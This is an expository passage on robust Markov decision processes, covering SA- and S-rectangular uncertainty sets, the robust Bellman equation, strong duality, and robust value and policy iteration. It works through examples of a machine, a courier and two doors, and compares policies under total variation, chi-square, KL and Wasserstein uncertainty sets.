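Even for one policy and one known start, there may be no single worst-case value function. The disturber's choice in a state that the process never reaches does not affect the return, but it does affect that state's value. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, with γ = 0.9, every kernel in the set gives a return of 4.5, while the value of an unvisited state ranges from −4.5 to 4.5. This is not a problem if some kernel gives the lowest value in every state at once, because one can then use that kernel's values. In the example with the single parameter p, no such kernel exists for the policy with y = ½,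 because the lowest value in the first state requires p = 1 and the lowest value in the second requires p = 0.

A designer can still run dynamic programming on a coupled set by ignoring the links between states. As Li and colleagues note, this solves the problem for a larger set, in which the disturber can combine choices from different kernels. The guarantee is valid for the original set but may be too pessimistic. For the random start above, the guarantee would be 0 instead of ¼.

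## What is SA-rectangularity, and why does it make the game solvable?

An uncertainty set is SA-rectangular if it doesn't link the state-action pairs. Treating the pairs separately is then exact, because the disturber's choice of next-state distribution at one pair doesn't limit its choice at any other. This gives the disturber the same freedom as the actor, so the game has a Bellman equation, and the standard algorithms for Markov decision processes solve it with one extra step.

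### The product condition

For each state s and action a, let U(s,a) be the set of next-state distributions that the kernels in U assign to that pair. The set U is SA-rectangular if

U = product of U(s,a) over all pairs (s,a).

U contains every kernel formed by picking one distribution from each U(s,a). A set is SA-rectangular if, for any two of its kernels, replacing the first kernel's distribution for one state-action pair with the second's always gives a kernel in the set.

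The machine's uncertainty set is SA-rectangular because the choice of a probability from [0.05, 0.25] for fast running doesn't affect the choice from [0.04, 0.06] for slow running. On a graph with one probability on each axis, the set is a rectangle, which explains the name.

Now suppose that both probabilities depend on the wear of a single bearing. As the wear increases, the probability for fast running rises from 0.05 to 0.25 and the one for slow running rises in step from 0.04 to 0.06. The two intervals are the same as before, but the set is now only the diagonal of the rectangle. It contains the pairs (0.05, 0.04) and (0.25, 0.06) but not (0.25, 0.04), so it is not SA-rectangular. (It is still S-rectangular, because the link is between two actions in the same state.)

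An uncertainty set is SA-rectangular if each of its conditions involves only one state-action pair. Limiting every entry of the kernel to within ε of its nominal value meets this requirement, as does limiting the distance from the nominal distribution separately at each pair. The doubly stochastic kernels in the Hamiltonian cycle proof do not meet it, because the condition on the probabilities entering a vertex combines entries from several states. A cap on the total deviation over all pairs also fails, because a large deviation at one pair leaves less for the others.

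The term "rectangularity" comes from economics. Epstein and Schneider introduced it for sets of probability measures, as Shapiro (2014) notes. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, applied it to Markov decision processes and proved that the main results of dynamic programming still hold. The journal version, Iyengar (2005), appeared the same year as Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005).

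Iyengar's project overlapped with Nilim and El Ghaoui's. He credited them with the first efficient methods for several kinds of set, but complained that an early report of theirs used the robust Bellman equation without recognising the condition that justifies it. The complaint also seems to apply to their conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, where the disturber picks a whole transition matrix for each action but the algorithm treats the rows separately. One of their example sets contains every matrix that fits the data well enough overall. This links the rows, because a poor fit in one row has to be balanced by a better fit in the others. For that set, the algorithm gives a valid bound on the worst case, but the bound may not be exact.

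### The disturber's own decision process

Suppose that the actor has settled on a stationary policy π and only the disturber still has to choose. With an SA-rectangular set, the disturber faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which Grand-Clément calls the adversarial MDP:

- The states and the discount factor are the same as before.
- In state s, the disturber's "action" is to pick a next-state distribution from U(s,a) for every action a.
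- The process then moves to s' with probability Σ π(a|s)P(s'|s,a), summed over a.
- The disturber's reward is the actor's expected reward with the sign reversed.

A deterministic stationary policy in this process assigns a distribution to each state-action pair, so it is a transition kernel. The product condition ensures that every such kernel belongs to U.

The disturber in this process often has infinitely many actions, such as every number from 0.05 to 0.25, but the standard theory still applies if each U(s,a) is closed, as the rest of this section assumes. Some kernel in U is then the worst from every starting state at once, so each state has a single worst-case value, which was not true in the example where one parameter p governed two states.

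For constant fast running, the disturber's Bellman equation is

v(W) = min over p in [0.05, 0.25] of [ 10 + 0.9(1 − p) v(W) ].

The minimum is at p = 0.25, which gives the worst-case value of 30.8 found earlier.

### The robust Bellman equation

For a next-state distribution p and a list of numbers x, one for each state, let p·x be the average of x(s') when s' is drawn from p. In the general case, the disturber's Bellman equation for a fixed policy is

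v(s) = min over P in U of Σ π(a|s) [ P(·|s,a)·(r + γv) ],

with the sum running over actions. Here p·(r + γv) is the same as r(s,a) + γ p·v, because the probabilities in p sum to 1. The first form also covers rewards that depend on the next state, which Iyengar allows. In that case the disturber affects the current reward as well as the future.

Each term of the sum contains the distribution for only one action. Because U is a product, the disturber can minimise each term separately, and the minimum passes inside the sum:

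v(s) = Σ π(a|s) min over p in U(s,a) of p·(r + γv).

For a coupled set, the right-hand side could be too low.

The actor's choice is now simple. For a given v, the minima are fixed numbers, one for each action, and π(·|s) only determines how to average them. An average can't exceed the largest number, so the actor can put all its probability on the action with the largest minimum. This gives the robust Bellman equation:

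v(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s,a) of p·(r + γv), for every state s.

The minimisation over p is called the inner problem. The robust Bellman operator T maps any value function v to the right-hand side, Tv. If each U(s,a) contains only the nominal distribution, T is the ordinary Bellman update.

### Why the equation has exactly one solution

The operator T is a γ-contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two value functions v and w to at most γ times what it was. To prove this, let d be the largest difference |v(s) − w(s)| over all states. Averaging differences of at most d gives at most d, so for every distribution p,

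p·(r + γv) ≤ p·(r + γw) + γd.

Since this holds for every p, it still holds after taking the minimum over p on both sides, and then the maximum over actions. Therefore Tv(s) ≤ Tw(s) + γd. Swapping v and w gives the same inequality in the other direction, so

max over s of |Tv(s) − Tw(s)| ≤ γ × max over s of |v(s) − w(s)|.

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is exactly one value function v* with Tv* = v*, and applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting value function.

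This proof does not use the product condition. Grand-Clément points out that rectangularity is needed only to interpret the solution as the value of an optimal policy. An algorithm that applies T will therefore also converge when the uncertainty set is coupled, with no sign that its answer may be too low.

The robust Bellman equation can give the correct value even when the uncertainty set is not rectangular. In the bearing example, the failure probabilities for both speeds are highest at the same level of wear, so the disturber can choose the worst case for both at once despite the link between them. Iyengar states that the equation characterises the robust value if and only if the set is rectangular, but the "only if" is too strong for an individual problem like this one.

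### Why it doesn't matter who chooses first

With v = v*, let π* be a policy that takes a maximising action in every state, and let P* be a kernel that solves the inner problem at every state-action pair, including pairs that π* never uses. The product condition guarantees that P* is in U.

If the actor plays π*, its expected return from any state s is at least v*(s) under every kernel in U, because v* solves the disturber's Bellman equation for π* and is therefore the worst-case value of that policy.

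If the disturber plays P*, the actor's expected return from s is at most v*(s) under every policy, including policies that use memory. With the kernel fixed at P*, the actor faces an ordinary Markov decision process, whose Bellman equation is

v(s) = max over a of P*(·|s,a)·(r + γv).

By the choice of P*, the solution is v*, so v* is the most the actor can achieve.

The actor can thus guarantee v*, and the disturber can prevent it from getting more. Max-min therefore equals min-max, a property called strong duality. In the machine example, if the disturber commits first to failure probabilities of 0.25 and 0.06, the actor's best reply is to run the machine slowly. The return is 38.96, the same as when the actor commits first.

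The order of play can matter when the set is coupled. In the random-start example, suppose p must be either 0 or 1. An actor that commits first can still guarantee only ¼. An actor that sees p first gets ½ in both cases, by playing safe if p = 0 and taking the risk if p = 1.

By the same argument, the actor gains nothing from memory or randomness, since π* is stationary and deterministic. Because v*(s) is the best guarantee from every state s, π* is optimal for every starting state, fixed or random.

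The argument doesn't require the set to be convex either. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, which rules out a short list of scenarios such as "the failure probability is either 0.05 or 0.25". For this reason, Iyengar considered convexity very restrictive. It is unnecessary here because p·(r + γv) is linear in p, so a mixture of two distributions can't give a lower value than both. For the same reason, some worst kernel always lies at a corner of the set (more generally, at an extreme point), as Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille note in *Beyond discounted returns* (2023). By contrast, no corner of the coupled set for the bow tie graph gave the worst case. Sets that are only S-rectangular do need convexity for strong duality.

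P* is not necessarily the worst kernel for every policy. Suppose one policy earns a lot in state 1 and little in state 2, while another does the opposite. The disturber would steer the first policy towards state 2 and the second towards state 1, but there may be no single kernel that does both. Testing some other policy against P* alone can therefore overstate its robust value.

Grand-Clément and colleagues also describe the problem as a turn-based game. The actor moves at each state s, and the disturber moves at each pair (s,a) by choosing the next-state distribution. Chance then picks the next state. Only one player decides at each point, so neither needs to randomise, as in chess. They use this connection to prove that a deterministic stationary policy is still optimal when the goal is the long-run average reward instead of the discounted return. With average reward, however, a worst kernel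 may not exist, and finding an optimal policy efficiently is a long-standing open problem.

### Robust value iteration

Since repeated application of T leads to v*, the simplest algorithm does just that:

1. Start with any value function, such as v(s) = 0 for every state.
2. For every pair (s,a), solve the inner problem with the current v.
3. Set the new v(s) to the largest of these minima over the actions in s.
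4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until v barely changes, then take a maximising action in each state.

On the machine, the failed state always has a value of 0, so v needs only one number, the value of the working state. The disturber always picks the highest allowed failure probabilities, at which the machine survives a step with probability 0.75 when run fast and 0.94 when run slow. Multiplying both by γ = 0.9 gives the update

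v ← max(10 + 0.675v, 6 + 0.846v).

Starting from zero, the algorithm produces the following values:

| Update | Fast | Slow | New value | Choice | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 6.00 | 10.00 | Fast | 28.96 |
| 2 | 16.75 | 14.46 | 16.75 | Fast | 22.21 |
| 3 | 21.31 | 20.17 | 21.31 | Fast | 17.65 |
| 4 | 24.38 | 24.03 | 24.38 | Fast | 14.58 |
| 5 | 26.46 | 26.63 | 26.63 | Slow | 12.33 |
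| 6 | 27.97 | 28.53 | 28.53 | Slow | 10.43 |
| Limit | 36.30 | 38.96 | 38.96 | Slow | 0 |

In the table, the choice switches from fast to slow at the fifth update. Fast running earns 4 more now but reduces the weight on the future from 0.846 to 0.675, so slow running is better once the future is worth more than 4/0.171 = 23.4. The value after n updates is the best guarantee for a machine that will run for only n more steps, so an operator with four steps left should run it fast, while one with five steps left should start slow. With the nominal failure probabilities, the future would have to be worth more than 88.9 to justify slow running. It is never worth more than 52.6, so ordinary value iteration always chooses fast.

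The contraction property ensures that after n updates, the largest error is at most γⁿ times the initial error. For the machine, this guarantees an error below 0.01 after 79 updates, although 48 are enough in practice because each update after the switch multiplies the error by 0.846 instead of 0.9. Convergence is much slower when γ is closer to 1. At γ = 0.99, the bound takes more than ten times as many updates to shrink by the same factor as at γ = 0.9.

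The initial error is unknown, so a practical stopping rule uses the size of the last change. If applying T changes no entry of v by more than ε(1 − γ), then v is within ε of v*. This holds because the error of v is at most the change plus the error of Tv, and the error of Tv is at most γ times the error of v.

Grand-Clément shows that if v is within ε of v*, a policy that takes the maximising actions for v has a robust value within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best, or 18ε when γ = 0.9. This bound can be extremely loose. After the fourth update on the machine, v is still off by 14.58, so the bound allows a loss of 262, far more than the machine could ever earn. But the maximising action for that v is slow running, which is already optimal.

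### Robust policy iteration

Policy iteration works with whole policies instead of gradually improving estimates of v*:

1. Start with any deterministic stationary policy.
2. Compute its worst-case value function by solving the disturber's own decision process.
3. In each state, switch to an action with the largest inner minimum under that value function, keeping the current action if it is among the best.
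4. Stop if no action changed. Otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose the operator starts with fast running, the optimal policy for the nominal kernel. Its worst-case value is 10/0.325 = 30.77. With this as the future value, fast running gives 30.77 again and slow running gives 6 + 0.846 × 30.77 = 32.03, so the policy switches to slow. The worst-case value of always running slow is 38.96. With that as the future value, fast running gives 36.30, which is less than 38.96, so the policy stays slow and the algorithm stops.

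After n rounds, the error is again at most γⁿ times the initial error. Policy iteration also reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds if it solves step 2 exactly, because each round improves the policy and there are finitely many deterministic policies. But step 2 requires solving a complete decision process in every round. Iyengar notes that in practice people usually replace that step with a few updates of value iteration.

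One way to carry out step 2 comes from Satia and Lave. They fixed a kernel, solved the linear equations for the policy's value, used this value to choose a worse distribution in each state, and repeated the process until nothing changed. Iyengar objected that they had not shown the procedure converges. It does converge, because it is ordinary policy iteration in the disturber's own decision process, and Grand-Clément's bound for that case shows that each round leaves at most γ times the previous error.

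A third standard method, linear programming, does not carry over so well. For an ordinary Markov decision process, one can find v* by minimising the sum of the values subject to

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') for every s and a.

In the robust version, the right-hand side becomes a minimum over distributions, and Iyengar points out that this makes the problem nonconvex. Grand-Clément gives a linear program for sets with finitely many corners, but it has a separate block of variables for every deterministic policy, which means more than a million blocks for 20 states and two actions.

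### The cost of one sweep

A sweep updates every state once. With S states and A actions, an ordinary sweep takes about S²A multiplications, because each of the SA state-action pairs requires an average over S next states. A robust sweep instead solves an inner problem at each pair, so its running time depends on how hard that problem is.

If the set at each pair is a list of K possible distributions, the disturber can try them all, so the sweep takes K times as long. For sets based on relative entropy, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are, Nilim and El Ghaoui reduce the inner problem to a search over a single number. The time per pair is proportional to S log(v_max/δ), where v_max is an upper bound on the values and δ is the accuracy of the inner solution. A robust sweep therefore takes only a logarithmic factor longer than an ordinary one. An inner accuracy of δ = (1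 − γ)ε/(2γ) is enough to find a policy within ε of the best.

General-purpose optimisation can be much slower. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare how long one update of a gradient-based method takes for different uncertainty sets. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they give a time of S²A for a known kernel and S⁴A for an arbitrary convex SA-rectangular set, a factor of 10,000 with 100 states. Their method brings the time back to S²A for sets that limit the distance from the nominal distribution. To do this, it generally ignores the requirement that probabilities can't be negative. They acknowledge that this may admit absurd models and make the policy more conservative than necessary.

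The product condition removes the links between state-action pairs, but each U(s,a) can still be complicated. Iyengar notes that solving the robust Bellman equation is still NP-complete in general, but becomes tractable when each U(s,a) is a sufficiently simple convex set.

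## Does it matter what the disturber sees and when it chooses?

An SA-rectangular set lets the disturber choose a separate next-state distribution for each action, so the disturber is as powerful as an opponent who sees the action before responding. A disturber that must choose without seeing the action is weaker, and the actor can often guarantee a higher return against it. It can also matter whether the disturber picks one transition kernel for the whole run or picks again at every step.

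### From information to uncertainty sets

Suppose the disturber chooses a move w at every step, and the environment then goes to s' with probability P(s'|s,a,w). The designer knows these probabilities but not the disturber's rule for choosing w, which may be randomized. For any fixed rule, averaging over w gives an ordinary transition kernel, and what the disturber sees determines which kernels it can produce.

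A disturber that sees the state and the action picks w with probability q(w|s,a), which gives

P(s'|s,a) = Σ q(w|s,a) P(s'|s,a,w),

with the sum running over w. The weights at one state-action pair don't restrict the weights at any other, so these kernels form an SA-rectangular set.

A disturber that sees only the state has to use the same weights for every action:

P(s'|s,a) = Σ q(w|s) P(s'|s,a,w).

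Its choice for one action now restricts the other actions in that state, but nothing links different states. The set is S-rectangular, meaning that

U = product of U(s) over all states,

where each member of U(s) lists a next-state distribution for every action in s. Every SA-rectangular set is also S-rectangular, but not the other way round. A disturber that sees neither the state nor the action has to use the same weights q(w) everywhere. This couples the states, and dynamic programming can then fail.

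An SA-rectangular set can make sense even if nobody is watching the actor. The operator of the machine, for example, had two separate unknowns, one for each speed.

### A choice between two roads

Suppose a courier has one parcel to deliver and can take either of two roads. Road 1 is open with probability p and road 2 with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. A delivery earns 1 and a closed road earns 0. If the courier takes road 1 with probability x, the expected reward is

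xp + (1 − x)(1 − p).

A disturber that does not see the courier's choice must pick one p for both roads. The formula is linear in p, so the worst case is at p = 0 or p = 1, and the courier is guaranteed the smaller of x and 1 − x. Tossing a coin (x = ½) guarantees ½, while always taking the same road guarantees 0.

A disturber that sees the choice can close whichever road the courier takes. The uncertainty set now contains every pair of probabilities for the two roads, including the pair in which both are closed. The guarantee is 0 for every policy, and the coin no longer helps because the disturber sees how it lands. Grand-Clément calls this larger set the SA-rectangular extension of the original set because it is the smallest SA-rectangular set that contains the original.

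Hiding the action helps the courier because what is bad for one road is good for the other. In the bearing example, heavy wear was the worst case for both speeds, so seeing the speed would not help the disturber.

### Taking turns or moving at the same time

In a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, two players' moves determine both the reward and the probabilities of the next state. An SA-rectangular problem corresponds to a turn-based stochastic game, in which the disturber moves after the actor chooses an action. Each step of the original problem takes two turns in the game, so the discount factor per turn is √γ, and the rewards are rescaled to match.

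An S-rectangular problem corresponds to a game with simultaneous moves. If U(s) is a polyhedron, Grand-Clément and colleagues note that the disturber needs only its corners as moves. Each state then becomes a table with a row for each action and a column for each corner. The entries are the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For the courier, the table is:

| | Only road 1 open (p = 1) | Only road 2 open (p = 0) |
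|---|---|---|
| Take road 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Take road 2 | 0 | 1 |

This is the game of matching pennies, in which a predictable player loses. The disturber knows the courier's policy, including the value of x, but not which road the courier will take today.

The difference between the two kinds of game is larger when the goal is the long-run average reward. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that there may then be no optimal policy for S-rectangular sets, unlike for SA-rectangular sets. When one does exist, it may need to depend on more than the current state.

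### How the actor should randomise

An even split is rarely the best choice. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent is trying to leave a room. Door 1 opens with probability p and leads to a total reward of 1, and door 2 opens with probability 1 − p and leads to a total reward of 2. If the door stays shut, the agent tries again at the next step, with γ = ½. If it tries door 1 with probability x each time, its expected return is

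V = 2 [ xp + 2(1 − x)(1 − p) ] / [ 1 + xp + (1 − x)(1 − p) ].

The worst case is again at p = 0 or p = 1, where V equals 4(1 − x)/(2 − x) and 2x/(1 + x) respectively. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at x = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73, which guarantees the agent a value of about 0.845. The agent should try the less valuable door nearly three times out of four, because if it tried that door less often, the disturber would keep the more valuable one shut. The best probability is irrational even though every number in the problem is rational, so an algorithm that works with fractions can only approximate it.

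If the disturber has to commit first, its best choice is also p = 0.73. Both doors are then worth 0.845, so the agent can't do better by favouring either one. This is why an S-rectangular set needs to be convex for strong duality. If only p = 0 and p = 1 were allowed, a disturber that committed first would have to leave one door always open. It would choose door 1, which would give the agent a value of 1. An agent that committed first to a stationary policy would still be guaranteed only 0.845, so the order of play would matter.

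Randomising also helps when the disturber has to share a limited amount of error among the actions in a state. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study sets that limit the total distance from the nominal kernel in each state. With Euclidean distance and a small enough radius, they show that the disturber can reduce the one-step value of a policy by

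σ × √( Σ π(a|s)² ),

where the sum runs over actions. The factor σ depends on the radius, the discount factor and how much the next-state values differ. The square root is 1 for a deterministic policy but only 0.71 for an even mix of two actions. The disturber does most damage by concentrating its errors on the actions that the actor uses most, so spreading the probability makes those errors less effective.

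Suppose σ = 2 and two actions have one-step values of 10 and 9 under the nominal kernel. Always taking the better action guarantees a value of 8. The best mix takes the better action with probability 0.69 and guarantees 8.18. The two actions' probabilities are proportional to 1.82 and 0.82, the amounts by which 10 and 9 exceed that guarantee. If the second action had a value below 8, the actor would never use it.

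Grand-Clément proves that the actor needs to mix at most d + 1 actions in any state where U(s) has dimension d. If a single parameter moves the kernel along a straight line, as p does for the doors, two actions are enough no matter how many are available.

### The proof of strong duality

The usual tool for showing that max-min equals min-max is Sion's minimax theorem. In its simplest form, it requires both players to choose from closed, bounded and convex sets, and the payoff to be linear in each player's choice when the other's is held fixed. The expected return J(π, P) does not generally meet the second requirement, because it multiplies the entries of the policy and the kernel over many steps. The one-step payoff does:

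Σ π(a|s) [ P(·|s,a)·(r + γv) ], summed over actions a.

For a closed, convex S-rectangular set, the proof works as follows:

1. In each state, the robust Bellman operator finds the action probabilities that maximise the minimum of this payoff over U(s). It is a γ-contraction for the same reason as in the SA-rectangular case, so it has exactly one fixed point, v*.
2. Set v = v*. By Sion's theorem, each state has a pair of choices, π*(·|s) and P*(·|s,·), that are best replies to each other and give a payoff of v*(s).
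3. Combine these choices over all the states. The result is a stationary policy π* and a kernel P*, and S-rectangularity ensures that P* belongs to U.
4. The rest of the argument is the same as for SA-rectangular sets. Playing π* guarantees the actor at least v*(s) from every state s, and playing P* prevents any policy from getting more.

Max-min and min-max therefore both equal v*, and π* is optimal for every starting state. Grand-Clément applies Sion's theorem at the same point but rearranges the optimisation problem instead of building the pair of strategies. He also gives a second proof, which extends John Nash's argument that every finite game has an equilibrium.

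Sion's theorem and the convexity it requires are unnecessary for SA-rectangular sets, because the disturber can find its worst reply to each action without knowing how often the actor will use it.

Conversely, Grand-Clément proves that if a closed, convex set is not S-rectangular, the robust Bellman equation gives the wrong value for some choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution. Iyengar's "only if" is therefore correct when the equation has to give the right value for every such choice.

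### Choosing once or at every step

The disturber in the minimax objective keeps one kernel for the whole run, so an actor with memory may be able to learn which kernel it faces.

Suppose that the courier now makes deliveries forever and that exactly one of the two roads is open, so p is either 0 or 1. Each round trip takes two steps, and the courier collects 1 on the way back if the road was open. With γ = 0.9, a courier who always took the open road would get

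0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.74.

A stationary policy takes road 1 with the same probability x on every trip. It earns 4.74x if road 1 is open and 4.74(1 − x) if road 2 is open, so the most it can guarantee is 2.37, at x = ½.

A courier with a memory can choose the first road by a coin toss and see whether it is open. That reveals p, so every later delivery succeeds. The expected return is ½ × 0.9 for the first trip plus 3.84 for the rest, or 4.29 in total, whichever road is open. No policy can guarantee more, because the courier must choose the first road without knowing which one is open.

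This uncertainty set is Grand-Clément's example in different terms. It is S-rectangular because the kernel is uncertain in only one state, but it isn't convex because it contains two kernels and none of their mixtures. If the designer adds the mixtures, the disturber can fix p = ½, so each road is open at random half the time. The courier then has nothing useful to learn, and every policy earns 2.37. Letting the disturber choose p again before each trip has the same effect on the guarantee, because the road that was open yesterday may be closed today.

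| Allowed values of p | When the disturber chooses | Best stationary policy | Best policy with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Once | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| 0 or 1 | Before every trip | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | Once | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | Before every trip | 2.37 | 2.37 |

The appropriate version depends on the application. A landslide may close one road for the whole year, while snow may close a different one every day. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) point out that using a fixed kernel means assuming that the real environment is itself a Markov decision process with the same states as the simulator. If the real environment has hidden variables, its behaviour will seem to depend on the past. They suggest covering this case with a disturber that has memory and can keep changing the kernel.

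For closed SA-rectangular sets, and for closed S-rectangular sets that are also convex, the optimal value is the same whether the disturber fixes one kernel or chooses again on each visit to a state. The one-step guarantee of the policy π* from the proof holds in every state and for every allowed choice, so it still holds if the disturber chooses differently on each visit. The disturber can already hold the actor to v* by playing P* throughout, so it gains nothing by changing the kernel.

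With a coupled set, letting the disturber choose again at each step can make it much stronger. If it sees the state before choosing, the links between states no longer restrict it, because it can use a different kernel in each state. For the robot pushing a crate, friction could be high during the push and low during the braking. A calculation that ignores the links gives the exact value against this disturber, but only a lower bound when the kernel is fixed. In the earlier example with the random start and a single parameter p, the guarantee falls from ¼ to 0 when the disturber can choose again.

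The disturber can gain from choosing a new kernel at each step, even if it must choose before seeing the current state. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and one action, where the reward is 1 whenever the process stays in the same state. One kernel sends the process to state 1 from everywhere, another sends it to state 2 from everywhere, and the disturber can also mix the two. By alternating between them, it makes the process switch states at every step, so the return is 0. With one fixed mixture, the lowest return it can achieve is 4.99 for γ = 0.9. The actor may also need a nonstationary policy against such a disturber. In another of his examples, the best stationary policy guarantees 0.30, while one that treats the first step differently guarantees 0.3125.

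### When dynamic programming works

Wang and colleagues work out when the robust Bellman equation gives the value of the game. They consider three levels of information for each player: the whole history, the current state and the time, or only the current state. Combining these levels with different kinds of uncertainty set, and with actors that may or may not randomise, gives 36 cases. For each case, they either show that the equation always holds or give a counterexample.

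| Uncertainty set | Actor's choices | Where the equation can fail |
|---|---|---|
| SA-rectangular | Random or deterministic | Nowhere |
| S-rectangular and convex | Random | Nowhere |
| S-rectangular, not convex | Random | The kernel is fixed, and the actor can use the time or the history |
| S-rectangular, convex or not | Deterministic only | The kernel is fixed, and the actor can use the time or the history; or the kernel depends on the state and time, and the actor can use the history |

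In every case where the equation can fail, the actor has more information than the disturber. Wang and colleagues connect these failures to learning, because the actor can learn about a disturber that cannot adapt, as the courier who guarantees 4.29 does.

An actor that isn't allowed to randomise can also improve its guarantee by switching actions on a fixed schedule. If the courier always takes the same road, the guarantee is 0. Alternating between the roads guarantees 2.12, because at least every second delivery succeeds. This gives the courier part of the benefit of randomising, and it doesn't require the courier to learn anything.

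Wang and colleagues compare the robust Bellman equation with a version in which the disturber moves before the actor at each step. If both versions have the same solution, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct value no matter how much each player knows about the past. This more general condition explains why the first two rows of the table contain no failures. SA-rectangular sets always meet it. S-rectangular sets meet it when Sion's theorem applies, which requires a convex set and an actor that can randomise.

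For the courier facing a fixed p of 0 or 1, the condition fails and robust value iteration gives a valid guarantee of 2.37, far below what a policy with memory can achieve. For fixed kernels, Wang and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning during the run, and prove that the resulting policy approaches the best possible guarantee as γ approaches 1. A long horizon helps the courier because learning which road is open takes about half a delivery off the total, whatever the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the courier who learns is guaranteed 49.3 out of a possible 49.7, while the best stationary policy guarantees 24.9.

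## How does the shape of the uncertainty set change the policy?

SA-rectangularity lets the disturber choose a next-state distribution separately at each state-action pair, but it doesn't specify which distributions are allowed. Designers usually pick a distance between probability distributions and a radius, and let U(s,a) contain every next-state distribution within that radius of the nominal one. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the distance affects its algorithms only through the inner problem. Two distances can still lead to different policies for the same nominal kernel.

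The example throughout this section is an action that leads to three next states worth 0, 50 and 100, with nominal probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The nominal average is 75. P denotes the nominal distribution, q the disturber's choice, v the next-state values and ρ the radius.

### Five kinds of set

The total variation distance, ½ Σ |q(s') − P(s')|, is half the L1 distance and equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With a radius of 0.1, the disturber moves 0.1 from the best state to the worst, so the average falls by 10, to 65. If the best state had a probability below 0.1, the disturber would take the remainder from the second best. An algorithm only has to sort the states by value to solve the inner problem, and it can use the same sort for every state-action pair in a sweep.

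A contamination set contains every mixture

q = (1 − R)P + R × (any distribution),

where R plays the role of the radius. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea to Huber's work in statistics in 1965. The disturber puts the whole share R on the worst state, so the worst-case average is (1 − R) P·v + R min v, or 67.5 for R = 0.1. This is the cheapest inner problem of the five, because it adds only one minimum per sweep.

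With a total variation set, the disturber replaces the luckiest tenth of outcomes with the worst state, while with a contamination set it replaces a random tenth. A contamination set therefore lies inside the total variation set of the same radius, so its guarantee is never lower.

Kumar and colleagues remark in their paper on policy gradients that contamination is equivalent to an opponent sometimes replacing the actor's action. This holds only if the replacement can send the process to any state. In the machine example, replacing slow running with fast running a tenth of the time raises the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.055, whereas contamination with R = 0.1 raises it to 0.145.

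The chi-square distance is Σ (q(s') − P(s'))² / P(s'). Dividing by P(s') makes it expensive for the disturber to change a small probability by a given amount. For a small enough radius, the worst-case average is

P·v − √(ρ Var(v)),

where Var(v) is the variance of the next-state value under P. Here the variance is 1,125, so a radius of 0.1 gives 75 − 10.6 = 64.4. The disturber multiplies the probability of each state by a factor that falls in a straight line as the state's value rises.

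For radii above 1.8, that factor is negative for the best state, and the formula is too pessimistic. At a radius of 4 it gives 7.9, while the true worst case is 15.8. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) gives a version that works for every radius. It treats all values above a cap c as equal to c, applies the same formula, and picks the cap that gives the highest result. In this case the best cap is about 59.

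This is a dual problem, which replaces the minimisation over distributions with a maximisation over a single number. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, derive exact duals for four of the five sets, all but contamination. Duals are especially useful when there are infinitely many states, because nobody can list the entries of q.

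The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, is Σ q(s') log(q(s')/P(s')). Its dual is

max over α > 0 of [ −α log Σ P(s') e^(−v(s')/α) − αρ ].

The disturber multiplies each probability by e^(−v(s')/α) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a radius of 0.05, the best α is about 115, and the average falls to 63.9. Each trial value of α requires one pass through the states.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total of probability times distance moved that turns one into the other, so it depends on how far apart the states are. Suppose the three states lie on a line, one unit apart, in order of value, and each step down lowers the value by 50. With a radius of 0.2, the disturber can reduce the average by 0.2 × 50 = 10, to 65. It can do this in several ways, such as moving 0.2 of the probability from the best state to the middle one or 0.1 from the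 best to the worst.

The Wasserstein dual is

max over λ ≥ 0 of [ Σ P(s') min over y of ( v(y) + λ d(s',y) ) − λρ ],

where d is the distance between states and λ is the price of moving one unit of probability by one unit of distance. The inner minimum finds the worst state near s', taking the cost of getting there into account. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (2020) uses this duality to connect robustness to changed dynamics with robustness to changed states. With S states, each trial value of λ takes about S² comparisons instead of S, unless the distance has a structure that an algorithm can exploit.

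### When the choice of set changes the best action

Now give the actor a second action with the same immediate reward, which leads with certainty to a state worth 70. (For the Wasserstein distance, place this state at 1.4 on the line, so that value still rises by 50 per unit.) Under the nominal kernel, the first action is better by 75 to 70. With the radii used above, the worst cases are:

| Set | Radius | Worst probabilities of 0, 50 and 100 | First action | Certain action | Robust choice |
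|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.200, 0.300, 0.500 | 65.0 | 63.0 | First |
| Contamination | 0.1 | 0.190, 0.270, 0.540 | 67.5 | 63.0 | First |
| Wasserstein | 0.2 | For example 0.200, 0.300, 0.500 | 65.0 | 60.0 | First |
| Chi-square | 0.1 | 0.171, 0.371, 0.459 | 64.4 | 70.0 | Certain |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.05 | 0.183, 0.356, 0.461 | 63.9 | 70.0 | Certain |

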